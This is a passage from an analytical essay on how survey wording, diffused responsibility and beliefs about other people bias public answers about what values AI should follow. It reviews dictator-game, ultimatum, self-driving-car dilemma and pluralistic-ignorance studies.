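4. A machine-learning algorithm studied the 30 choices, predicted what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and made that choice for her. This round paid about as much as the one the computer had picked.

The dictators knew all this before they started. The researchers then varied whom the algorithm would affect, with 30 to 34 dictators in each version.

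| Whom the algorithm's choices paid | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices when the players' interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Her own pair and a later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and her pair also earned half of what the later pair got | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but she might get the partner's share of that extra payment | 58.7% | 48.4% |
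| Her own pair only, but she might get the partner's share | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Learning that the algorithm would also decide for strangers in a later session made no detectable difference. Dictators became much less selfish only when they had a 50% chance of being in their partner's position for the extra payment.

Klockmann and colleagues argue that this change was too large for self-interest to explain. They estimated how much weight dictators put on their partner's earnings, on a scale where 0 is pure selfishness and 0.5 is equal concern. The possible swap gave a purely selfish dictator a reason to raise that weight by 0.1, but the observed rise was 0.16 when the dictator was ahead of her partner and 0.29 when she was behind. The raw choices support the argument less well. A purely selfish dictator would take the selfish option in every round without a swap and in 80% of rounds when a swap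 was possible. That 20-point drop is larger than the 14-point change among real dictators.

The dictators' lack of response to the later pair seems to contradict the ultimatum-game results, in which people gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers. One difference is that all of the dictators knew they were training an algorithm, while the ultimatum-game control group did not. Any effect of knowing about training was therefore already present in the dictators' baseline.

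*Training and Oversight of Algorithms in Social Decision-Making*, a larger study, compared people who were training an algorithm with people who were not. It measured the social value orientation of 1,290 people, or how they divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Telling participants that their answers would be input to an algorithm did not significantly change their answers. They answered more selfishly only when the algorithm came with selfish answers already selected, compared with generous ones or none. Pre-selected answers might influence people whoever supplied them. Participants thought the selfish defaults had influenced them less than the generous ones did. A developer who asks people to correct an AI's draft answers may therefore get back something close to the draft.

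The type of task may explain why knowing about the training changed behaviour in one game and not in the others. In the ultimatum game, a player who receives a bad offer can reject it, giving up a few cents to teach the AI fairness. When she divides the money herself, nobody has wronged her, and teaching fairness means giving up her own advantage. If so, knowing about the training makes people stricter about how others behave without making them more generous. To test this, researchers would need to give both tasks to the same people.

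People can also answer differently when an AI is their audience. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI is assessing them, because they believe that AI values analytical qualities. Respondents who discuss their hopes with an AI interviewer, as the Claude users in Anthropic's study did, might adjust their answers similarly.

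### Sharing responsibility with other trainers

A person who answers a public survey about AI is usually one of hundreds or thousands of respondents. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested how this affects people's choices by varying the share of the algorithm's training data that came from each dictator. The procedure was otherwise the same. The 34 dictators in the first row below also appear in the first row of the previous table, so the two papers are not fully independent.

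| Who trained the algorithm | Whom its choice paid | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | Her own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator and 99 earlier ones | Her own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| The dictator and one earlier one | Her own pair and the earlier dictator's pair | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator alone | A different pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

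Dictators who supplied only 1% of the data were about 9 points more selfish overall than those who supplied all of it, and 14 points more selfish in the rounds where one player's gain was the other's loss.

Klockmann and colleagues attribute this difference to responsibility. They conclude that people who fully control what happens to someone else behave less selfishly than people who share that control, whether or not their own money is involved. Another possible explanation is that the dictators were making up for lost earnings. A dictator who trains the algorithm alone affects her own earnings twice, through the round that the computer picks and through the algorithm's choice. With 99 other trainers, she loses nearly all of the second effect and might take more in the 30 rounds to compensate. The last row of the table tests this explanation. Those dictators had no influence on their own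 future earnings, because their algorithm decided for strangers, yet they were no more selfish than the first group.

The groups were small, and some of the results are only just statistically significant. The main comparison has a p-value of 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in forty, and the evidence weakens further when the researchers adjust for age, gender and field of study. The "no more selfish" result is also imprecise, since the published standard errors suggest the true difference between the first and last groups could plausibly be as large as 8 points in either direction. The second and last groups make a more useful comparison because neither had much influence on its own future earnings. They differ by about 8 points, a little over twice the standard error, which supports the responsibility explanation.

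Sharing the training with one other person had nearly the same effect as sharing it with 99. If responsibility works this way, it depends on whether a person can say that the outcome was not entirely her doing, and a survey of ten people would have the same effect on its respondents as a survey of ten thousand.

The researchers also asked dictators in the three lower groups to predict what an algorithm trained by other people would choose in three test cases. Dictators who predicted more selfish choices tended to choose more selfishly themselves, whereas the formula for overstatement implies that people trying to offset others' selfishness would choose more generously. Among dictators training an algorithm for strangers, each additional selfish prediction went with a 13.5-point rise in their own selfish choices. The rise was 7.6 points among those who shared the training with one other person,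 and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points among those who shared it with 99.

This might mean that people copy what they expect of others. It might equally mean that selfish people assume everyone is like them, particularly since they made their predictions after their own choices. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people whose choices hardly count don't need to believe others are selfish to excuse themselves. However, the 13.5-point and 5.3-point estimates are so uncertain that the difference between them could be due to chance.

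### Why a vote that hardly counts may be more moral

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009) that reducing people's influence makes them behave better. They assume that voters get some satisfaction from voting for what they think is right, whether or not it wins. Voting against one's own interests harms the voter only if that vote decides the result, which almost never happens in a large election.

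Suppose that an AI which put its owner first would be worth $50 more to a respondent than an impartial one, even after allowing for her concern for other people. Suppose too that giving the high-minded answer feels as good to her as receiving 10 cents. If p is the chance that her answer decides the matter, she asks for impartiality when

$0.10 > p × $50,

which is true whenever p is below 1 in 500. If she were deciding alone, she would choose the loyal AI. On a panel of 100, with a 1% chance of being decisive, impartiality would cost her an expected 50 cents, and she would still choose the loyal one. In a survey of 1,000, it would cost her 5 cents, and she would ask for impartiality.

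The theory also predicts that if voting takes effort and is unlikely to change anything, the people who vote will tend to be those who get the most satisfaction from doing the right thing. An open online vote on AI values could therefore attract unusually high-minded participants and also lead each of them to answer more high-mindedly. The paper's laboratory elections gave results consistent with the theory.

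This seems to be the reverse of what happened to the dictators, mainly because they could earn money by being selfish. When a dictator took the larger share, the computer could pick that round and pay her, however little the algorithm learned from her choice. Going from sole trainer to one of a hundred roughly halved the expected cost of being generous, because it removed the cost in the algorithm's round but not in her own. In the election model, the cost of being generous falls towards zero.

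The two results still conflict somewhat. If a generous act felt equally good regardless of its influence, halving its cost should have made the dictators slightly more generous, but they became more selfish. The satisfaction must have shrunk too, perhaps because being generous feels less worthwhile when 99 other people also shape the result. Feddersen and his co-authors treat the satisfaction as coming from the act of voting itself, but the dictator experiment suggests that it depends partly on feeling responsible for the outcome.

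### What each result predicts for a survey of a thousand people

An ordinary survey is closer to the election than to the dictator game, because a respondent who ticks "the AI should put me first" gets nothing for it immediately. Even if sharing responsibility with 999 others reduces her satisfaction from answering impartially from 10 cents to 6, that still exceeds the expected cost of 5 cents. She would do better by answering selfishly only if her satisfaction shrank as fast as the cost. So the most likely bias in a large survey is towards more impartial answers than the same people would give if each were deciding alone.

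Such an answer is not sincere in the sense used here, but it isn't strategic either, since the respondent is not trying to move the result. She resembles the person who wants to look good, with herself as the audience. She and the overstater may both ask for full impartiality, but for opposite reasons: the overstater hopes that her answer will have an effect, and the moral voter can afford hers because it almost certainly won't. Increasing the perceived influence of each answer should make the moral voter more self-interested, without giving the overstater any reason to stop exaggerating. (Researchers can vary this by randomising whether a survey counts.)

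The dictator experiment is a better guide to what happens when developers train models on people's ordinary use of AI. Someone who tells her assistant to drive a hard bargain, or gives a high rating to a reply that flatters her, benefits immediately, while her effect on the next model is mixed in with that of millions of other users. Like the dictator, she has both an incentive to be selfish and an excuse for it. A company could therefore survey its users and find that they want an impartial AI, then train on their behaviour and get one that favours whoever is using it. Neither the survey nor the behaviour would show what those users would choose if each had to decide alone for everybody.

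## Do respondents give their own opinion or what they take society's to be?

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) asked people about self-driving cars in three different wordings to find out whether respondents report what they think society's view is. A journal published a later version of their working paper, *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, in 2022.

Their first experiment had 529 participants. Most were university students in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Japan, and 82 came through social media. They watched up to fifteen animations of a car that could not avoid a crash and swerved into one group of pedestrians to save another. Each group had one to three people, who could be children, adults or seniors. Participants rated the driver's choice from one star (total disagreement) to five (total agreement). Some read that the driver was human, some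 read that it was an AI, and some rated seven human decisions followed by eight AI ones.

On average, the AI's decisions received 0.10 stars more than the human's, a difference well within what chance could produce. Participants who rated both kinds of driver gave the AI about 0.10 stars less, which was not statistically significant either. People therefore showed no clear bias against AI when they judged particular decisions.

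After the ratings, each participant rated their agreement with a single statement on the same five-star scale. The plain version was "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions." Other participants saw it with a few words added at the start to ask for either their own opinion or society's. Three of the six versions were about "experienced drivers" instead of autonomous cars, and agreement with those averaged 3.67 stars.

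| Opening words | Average agreement with allowing AI drivers | Shortfall from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 0.80 |
| "Regardless of what society may think, according to your personal opinion" | 3.29 | 0.38 |
| "Regardless of your personal opinion, according to society" | 2.85 | 0.82 |

The personal wording reduced the 0.80-star penalty for AI in the plain wording by 0.42 stars. The society wording made almost no difference, so Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suggest that people probably took the plain statement as a question about society. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference between the plain and society wordings could plausibly be almost 0.4 stars in either direction, about as large as the effect of the personal wording.

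In Hiroshima University's press release *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making*, Caro-Burnett says that the difference between AI and human drivers "vanishes" when participants separate their answers from society's. In the working paper, however, participants were still warier of AI drivers than of human ones when they spoke for themselves. Nearly half the difference, 0.38 stars, remained, and the paper states that the personal wording "does not completely eliminate the bias against AI". The press release accompanied the 2022 journal version, so the estimates may have changed between the two versions.

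### Estimating the weight of society's view

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko describe an answer as a weighted mix of two things, the respondent's own view and what she believes society's view to be:

answer = (1 − λ) × own view + λ × believed social view.

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, when a respondent answers purely for herself, to 1, when she answers purely for society. The authors assume that the personal wording sets λ to 0 and the society wording sets it to 1. They can then work out λ for the plain wording from where its answers fall between the answers to the other two.

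To three decimal places, AI's shortfall was 0.797 stars in the plain wording, 0.378 in the personal wording and 0.816 in the society wording. If the plain answers are a mix of the other two,

0.797 = (1 − λ) × 0.378 + λ × 0.816.

Solving for λ gives

λ = (0.797 − 0.378) / (0.816 − 0.378) = 0.419 / (0.419 + 0.019) ≈ 0.96.

In the full model, part of every answer can also come from the unconscious effects of being in an experiment. These effects cancel out of the calculation if they are the same in all three wordings.

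The paper's own estimate of the social weight is 0.956 for the whole sample, or 0.978 with a method that treats the stars as ranked categories instead of equal steps. Excluding participants who failed the checks for careless answers raises these estimates to 1.10 and 1.20. All four estimates are significantly different from 0 at the 5% level, but not from 1. The paper concludes that the social weight is positive and close to one.

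They also report the effects of the wordings for three narrower samples. Applying the same formula to all five gives the following weights.

| Participants included | Number | Shortfall, plain | Shortfall, personal | Shortfall, society | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 528 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Passed the checks | 333 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Passed, without social media recruits | 290 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
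| The same, adjusted for the kind of driver they had rated | 290 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.37 |
| The same, without those who rated both kinds | 208 | 1.06 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 2.49 |

A weight (λ) above 1 makes no sense within the model, because one part of a mix can't exceed 100% of the whole. It means the plain statement drew harsher answers than either the personal or the society version, which happened in every sample but the first. Chance could easily explain this, because the formula divides by the gap between the personal and society answers, so a small change in that gap changes λ a lot. In the full sample, shifting the society estimate by one standard error in either direction would put λ anywhere from 0.66 to 1.70.

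The shortfall in the personal answers is steadier, between 0.38 and 0.48 in all five samples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the personal wording softens people's answers than that society's view makes up 96% of an ordinary answer. Even if the estimate of 0.96 is accurate, it is an average, because the model uses the same weight for everyone. It could mean that each person relies almost entirely on society's view, or that nearly everyone takes the question to be about society while a few answer for themselves.

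### Other explanations for the gap

The phrase "regardless of what society may think" could change the answer. Participants may take it as a hint that society has a view and that an independent-minded person might disagree with it. Suppose the answers to the plain wording were sincere. Participants who didn't know what society thought might have assumed it agreed with them, and so answered the society wording in much the same way. Those who saw the personal wording might have wanted to show independence, and so been more lenient toward AI. This would produce the same three averages without anyone giving society's presumed view as their own.

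The estimated weight, λ, does not help to rule this out. Even if half of the 0.42-star gap came from people showing independence, λ would fall only from 0.96 to 0.92, because it measures where the plain answers lie between the other two sets of answers, not how far apart those sets are. Asking for "your own view" without mentioning society would be a better check.

The answers about human drivers could also have helped test whether the personal wording makes people more agreeable in general. If it does, people should have been more willing to trust human drivers too. But the authors pooled these answers from all three wordings into one baseline, so any general effect of the personal wording appears in their results as a more favorable attitude to AI.

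The experiment was run twice at Shimane University in Japan, and the first session used only the plain wording. The plain-wording group therefore contains extra Japanese students, and if those students were unusually wary of AI, part of the apparent effect of the wording is a difference between countries. The significance tests allow for similarities among participants from the same place, but such tests tend to overstate certainty when there are only a few places.

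Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's checks for careless answers removed 37% of participants. In three of the fifteen scenarios, the driver hit three people to save one or two of the same age group. They excluded anyone who gave one of these decisions three stars or more, as well as anyone who averaged less than five seconds a question. The star rule was strict, since three stars meant "almost indifferent". The personal wording softened answers with or without these participants, so the exclusions made little difference to the main finding. The pilot interviews are more worrying for a study of sincere opinion. Among the people interviewed about such ratings, a few had misunderstood the task, but more admitted that they had answered untruthfully because they feared someone was monitoring them.

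The contrast between the ratings and the statements is weaker evidence than the contrast between wordings, because the ratings and the statements measure different things. A person can approve of what an AI did in fifteen crashes and still object to letting AIs decide, perhaps because she wonders who would be held responsible for a mistake. The statements also compare "experienced drivers" with autonomous cars without describing the cars' record. Either of these could lower the score for AI without any influence from society.

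The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify acceptable to whom. A respondent who takes it to mean "acceptable to people in general" is reading it in one of its ordinary senses, but a researcher who then counts her description of society as her own preference is making a mistake.

### A staged vote and an imposed policy

If people rely on society's view when they answer, learning what society has decided should change their answers. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's second experiment, with 563 participants in Bolivia, India, Japan and the United States, provides some evidence on this, although its main purpose was to compare two ways of introducing a policy.

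Everyone rated decisions by AI drivers, as before. The control group went straight to the ratings. A second group first voted in a staged referendum on whether to let AI make ethical decisions, waited while a computer supposedly counted the votes, and were always told that the yes side had won. A third group read that the government had recently allowed autonomous cars to make such decisions, and said whether they disagreed or accepted the judgement of the government's experts. At the end, the researchers told the second and third groups that no such law or referendum existed.

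Neither treatment had a detectable effect across the four countries combined. The authors then divided the countries by the quality of their political institutions and found effects in opposite directions.

| Change in ratings from the control group, in stars | Japan and United States | Bolivia and India |
|---|---|---|
| Staged referendum | +0.28 | −0.22 |
| Imposed policy | +0.05 (within chance) | −0.15 |

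Respondents in Bolivia and India rated AI lower after hearing that it had won the vote, whereas people who simply adopted the majority's view should have rated it higher. Perhaps people discount a majority when they distrust whoever counted the votes, which is close to the paper's explanation. Taking part in the vote may also have mattered more than the result. Among Japanese and American participants who passed the checks, those who had voted against AI and lost still rated its decisions 0.17 stars higher than the control group did, although opponents would be expected to give lower ratings than a control group that included supporters. Opponents who had the policy imposed on them rated AI 0.28 stars lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

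The split by country is fragile. The authors grouped the countries by general indices of development and trust in government, and do not report whether participants themselves trusted their governments. With only two countries in each group, the difference could equally reflect wealth, road safety or experience with advanced cars. Recruitment is a less likely explanation, since each pair included one student sample and one from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. But about half of the Indian participants failed the checks. When the authors excluded everyone who failed, the combined effect of the two treatments shrank from +0.16 to +0.09 stars in Japan and the United States, and from −0.19 to −0.10 in Bolivia and India, where it was no longer statistically significant.

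### What people believe others think about AI

When respondents report society's view, their answers are only as accurate as their understanding of society. In the first experiment, participants attributed about twice as much wariness of AI to society as they expressed themselves (0.82 stars against 0.38). They may have been right, since most were students and the public could well be more cautious. But if the public's own views were closer to the students', this would be pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others think.

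The classic example comes from surveys of Princeton undergraduates that Prentice and Miller published in 1993. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. One survey varied whether students rated themselves or others first, in case the first answer influenced the second.

Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, avoided the problem by putting the two questions to different people. They asked one representative sample of 1,000 American adults whether they supported policies to protect future generations, and asked another 1,000 how much support they thought other Americans would give. The second sample greatly underestimated the support that the first expressed. Caro-Burnett and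 Kaneko could not compare a population's guesses with its own answers in this way, because they never surveyed the "society" they asked about.

People's own support for the policies rose when Law and colleagues told them how much support the policies really had. This complicates the weighted mix, which treats a person's own view and her belief about society as separate. If her belief about society shapes her own view, telling her to ignore society will not remove its influence. The effect may not extend to behaviour. On another issue, climate change, Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* cautions that correcting people's beliefs may not lead them to act.

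Research on AI suggests a similar misperception. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports one survey and three laboratory experiments with a total of 1,070 participants. They consistently thought other people were less positive about AI than those people really were. This made them less willing to adopt AI themselves, partly because it seemed riskier and less likely to work. The results are in the direction one would expect from the self-driving car study, although being willing to use a product is different from having a view about which values it should follow.

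People do not imagine that others are more reluctant in every respect. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes research in which people expected others to use AI tools for their messages more often than they would themselves. There is no contradiction in thinking that other people like AI less and use it more. But it does mean that a developer could not correct for such beliefs with one adjustment in favour of AI. (Beliefs about how selfish other people are raise a separate problem.)

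Some researchers try to measure only what respondents think society's view is, and pay them for getting it right. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, showed 1,153 people in Britain eleven ways of dividing £10 between two people. For some participants a person had chosen the division, and for others a large language model had chosen it on that person's behalf. Participants rated how socially appropriate each division was, and could earn 50p if their rating for a randomly chosen division matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to set their own opinion aside.

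Participants expected the public to consider an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or a language model made it, but they rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the language model made them. Even the equal split was rated about 0.2 points lower, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, participants thought it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They seem to believe that the public holds AI to a stricter standard when it divides money, but does not object to AI enforcing fairness.

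The British result and the crash ratings differ in the way we would expect if much of the wariness lies in what people believe about each other. People who judged an AI's decisions for themselves showed no clear bias against it, while people who guessed how others would judge an AI's decisions expected a bias. But the participants came from different countries, and dividing £10 is very different from choosing whom a car should hit.

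A survey of AI values could separate respondents' own views from their expectations of others by dividing one sample into three groups. The first would say which principle they themselves want an AI to follow, in a question that does not mention society. The second would answer the usual question about what AI "should" do, and the third would earn a bonus for correctly predicting the first group's answers. If the second group's answers resembled the third's more than the first's, the usual question would be measuring what respondents expect others to prefer more than what they prefer themselves. The first group's answers would also show whether those expectations were accurate.

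## How do expectations about other people change what people ask of AI?

A respondent's beliefs about other people can change what she wants from an AI, as well as how she reports it. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; later version in *Science*, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that must kill either their own passenger or a larger number of pedestrians.

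Most respondents approved of a car that saves the most people. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median answer for how cars should behave was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

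Far fewer people wanted to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others. In the third survey, people who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance. But their median likelihood of buying the car, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 19 if it would sacrifice them both and 50 if it would protect them. The fourth survey asked people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

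Respondents did not want a law requiring the sacrifice either. In the fifth survey, average support for one stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when a self-driving car could save ten lives. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

The purchase figures are also stated preferences, because respondents were paid 25 cents each to judge a product that none of them could buy. The gap also depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which re-examines these results, reports that people who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths. Some of the reluctance to buy therefore seems to come from wanting to protect family rather than from selfishness. The same paper puts average car occupancy well below 1.5,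 which means that more than half of cars carry only the driver.

People may also support policies that favour a technology they don't want to use themselves. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, a survey of American local officials, found much more support for policies favouring self-driving cars than willingness to use one.

### Why one person can want both cars

Suppose a city of a million people has ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Each year, 100 pedestrians die if every car protects its passenger, and ten passengers die if every car is impartial. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million, assuming that everyone drives and walks equally often.

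| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 10 | 110 |
| Her car is protective | 0 | 100 |

A protective car lowers a resident's risk by 10, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses one, each resident faces a risk of 100, compared with 10 if everyone chooses an impartial car. Economists call this a social dilemma. A resident who wants impartial cars for others and a protective one for herself is being consistent, since that combination gives her the lowest risk in the table.

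The table also suggests that she should welcome a law requiring impartial cars, because it would cut her risk from 100 to 10. Bonnefon's respondents mostly opposed one. They may have pictured themselves only as passengers, or disliked the idea of a government deciding when their car should kill them. They may also have doubted that the law would cover enough of the cars around them. If a share q of cars drive themselves, and human drivers always protect themselves, the risk for someone who buys a self-driving car under the law is

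10 + 100 × (1 − q).

Without the law it is 100. The law therefore makes her safer only if q is above 0.1, or one car in ten. Hardly any cars drove themselves in 2015, so someone thinking about the next few years could want everyone to have impartial cars and still object to a law that applied only to the first buyers.

These numbers leave out ordinary accidents, which self-driving cars might greatly reduce. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring impartial cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from buying self-driving cars.

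### Cooperating if others do, or wanting a rule because they won't

People who expect others to be selfish may respond in two ways. Conditional cooperators, who make sacrifices for the common good if others do too, ask for a more selfish AI because they expect others to choose one. People who want insurance against others' choices ask for a stricter rule that binds everyone.

The standard evidence for conditional cooperation comes from a 2001 experiment by the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr. Groups of four students each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 to each member of the group, so a player who contributed g tokens earned

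20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions).

Each student earned 32 if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed, but each token a student contributed cost her 1 and returned only 0.4 to her. The students stated in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, and these plans could determine their pay. About half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Roughly 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14% matched the others up to a point and then gave less. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others' average.

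This method measures a person's preference separately from her beliefs, because she answers for every case without having to guess which one will occur. A survey of AI values could do the same by asking respondents which AI they would want if 10%, 50% or 90% of other people had impartial AIs.

The insurance motive is harder to identify because a conditional cooperator may also support a binding rule, which guarantees that others will do their part. Respondents with these two motives should react differently if they learn that other people are less selfish than they had thought.

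| Motive | What she asks of her own AI when free to choose | How much she wants a rule binding everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | Becomes more impartial | May still accept one, but needs it less as a guarantee |
| Insurance | Changes little | Falls, because there is less to insure against |

A more direct test would tell respondents that everyone else's machine is already impartial and will stay that way. A conditional cooperator should then choose an impartial machine too. Someone who wanted the rule only for protection would already have that protection, so she could choose the protective machine, which gives her a risk of 0 in the table.

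The car surveys offer some weak evidence on both motives. If people were willing to accept impartial cars as long as others had them too, a law should make those cars more attractive. Yet the median likelihood of buying was 21 for a car under such a law and 19 for an impartial car in the third survey, which didn't mention a law. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys used different people and scenarios, and the law may have put off people who dislike regulation. There is little more support for the insurance motive. Respondents to the first survey expected manufacturers to make cars somewhat less impartial than they should be, with a median of 70 for what cars would do and 85 for what they ought to do. That gave them a modest reason to want a law, but the different people in the later surveys still opposed it.

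In *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, Vesely and Kim (2024) found that among 2,864 people in Germany and Spain, support for strict oversight of commercial AI research was associated with attitudes to risk and with altruism. The link with risk would be expected if people want oversight as insurance, and the link with altruism suggests that concern for others also matters. But neither link shows that beliefs about other people produced the support, because a person can worry about risks from the technology itself without expecting other people to behave badly.

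A person who wants a rule as insurance must also trust whoever enforces it. The free-speech campaign group FIRE cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online, even if this somewhat limited free expression. It contrasts this with a 2024 Axios poll in which more Americans feared misinformation from politicians than from AI. FIRE concludes that the public seems willing to give power to the people it distrusts most. FIRE may be right, but the polls used different samples, so the people who wanted restrictions may not have been the ones who distrusted politicians.

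### How accurate are these expectations?

If most people are too pessimistic about others, both motives will lead them to ask for different things than they would if they knew the truth. Research on AI has found several misperceptions, but none exactly like this one. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* reports that people think others are less positive about AI than others really are, and that this mistake has a medium-sized effect on people's own intentions to use AI.

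Experts make such mistakes too. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 AI safety researchers for their own views and to predict the community's. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that the community would see safety research as incompatible with research on making AI more capable, and they overestimated about 2.5-fold how much colleagues valued high intelligence over other qualities. But they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues considered promising, perhaps because researchers discuss these constantly. If so, people should be most mistaken about opinions that others seldom voice, such as how impartial they want an AI to be.

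Believing that others are selfish is a different mistake from believing that they dislike AI. In the 1990s, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that people overestimated how strongly self-interest shapes others' attitudes and behaviour. For example, participants greatly overestimated how much an offer of money would affect other people's willingness to give blood. More recently, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reported 12 studies with 2,615 participants, who consistently overestimated how much other people believe that one person's gain must be another's loss. Someone who makes this mistake might well expect her neighbour to ask for an AI that puts its owner first.

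The largest body of evidence on how people misjudge others' willingness to cooperate concerns climate change. The Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. People were also more likely to say yes if they expected more others to, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra percentage point in their guess.

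If that link were entirely causal, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But generous people may just assume that everyone is like them, in which case the correction would raise willingness by less.

Other surveys show similar errors. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Between 66% and 80% supported the main climate policies, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covered 11 countries and found that people underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil.

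Some of this underestimation may come from how people estimate proportions rather than from a low opinion of others. Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch argue that people guess too close to the middle when they estimate any proportion, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* quotes Tiede as saying that this could account for part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance. In the larger surveys, it seems to explain only part of the gap. A pull towards 50% would turn a true 69% into a guess between 50% and 69%, but the average guess was 43%. Unless guesses are pulled towards a point well below 50%, people also expect too little of one another.

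### Telling people the true figures

Tiede and colleagues tested what people do as well as what they say, in five experiments with 5,081 participants in Germany and the United States. They first described the experiments in the preprint *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*. In one experiment, they asked participants whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. Carbon Brief reports the results, shown below with participants' guesses about each other.

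| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

Participants predicted others' statements almost correctly but greatly overestimated their donations. The tendency to guess towards the middle may explain much of the overestimate, since 4% leaves little room to guess too low. Tiede cautions that the statements and donations are not fully comparable, and that more people might have given with more time to decide and a choice of charity.

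In two further experiments, the researchers told some participants that 68% of people were willing to contribute, told others that 4% had donated, and told a control group nothing. Participants who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate, but actual donations did not clearly differ between the three groups. In the 11-country study, telling people the true level of agreement also had little effect. The only possible change was a very small rise, of 0.05 standard deviations, in people's willingness to voice their own pro-climate opinion.

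So information about others can change what people say more easily than what they do at their own expense. One possible reason is that participants learned from the figure what the researchers wanted to hear. They may also have believed the figure and still found 1% of their income too much to pay. Conditional cooperators could also reasonably ignore the figure, because they care about what others do and cannot infer how many will pay from being told that 68% are "willing".

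The difference between overstaters and conditional cooperators matters for any attempt to correct the answers in a survey of AI values. Overstaters need to know what other people say, while conditional cooperators need to know which AIs other people will actually use. If people describe themselves as more impartial than they are, publishing survey results could make overstaters more moderate but wrongly reassure conditional cooperators that others will use impartial AIs. Publishing figures on behaviour might do the opposite, and lead someone who was prepared to accept an impartial AI to decide that she would be the only one.

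The difference is smaller when a respondent chooses a rule for everybody. If a developer promises to give all its users the same AI, the respondent no longer has to predict which version other users would choose. She still has to consider people who use another company's AI, just as the buyer of an impartial self-driving car has to consider human drivers.

### Thinking that others are easily fooled

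People may also want limits on AI because they think others are gullible. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison used the term "third-person effect" in 1983 for people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Later researchers proposed that this belief makes people want restrictions. For example, someone who is sure she can spot a fake video may still want to ban such videos to protect those who can't.

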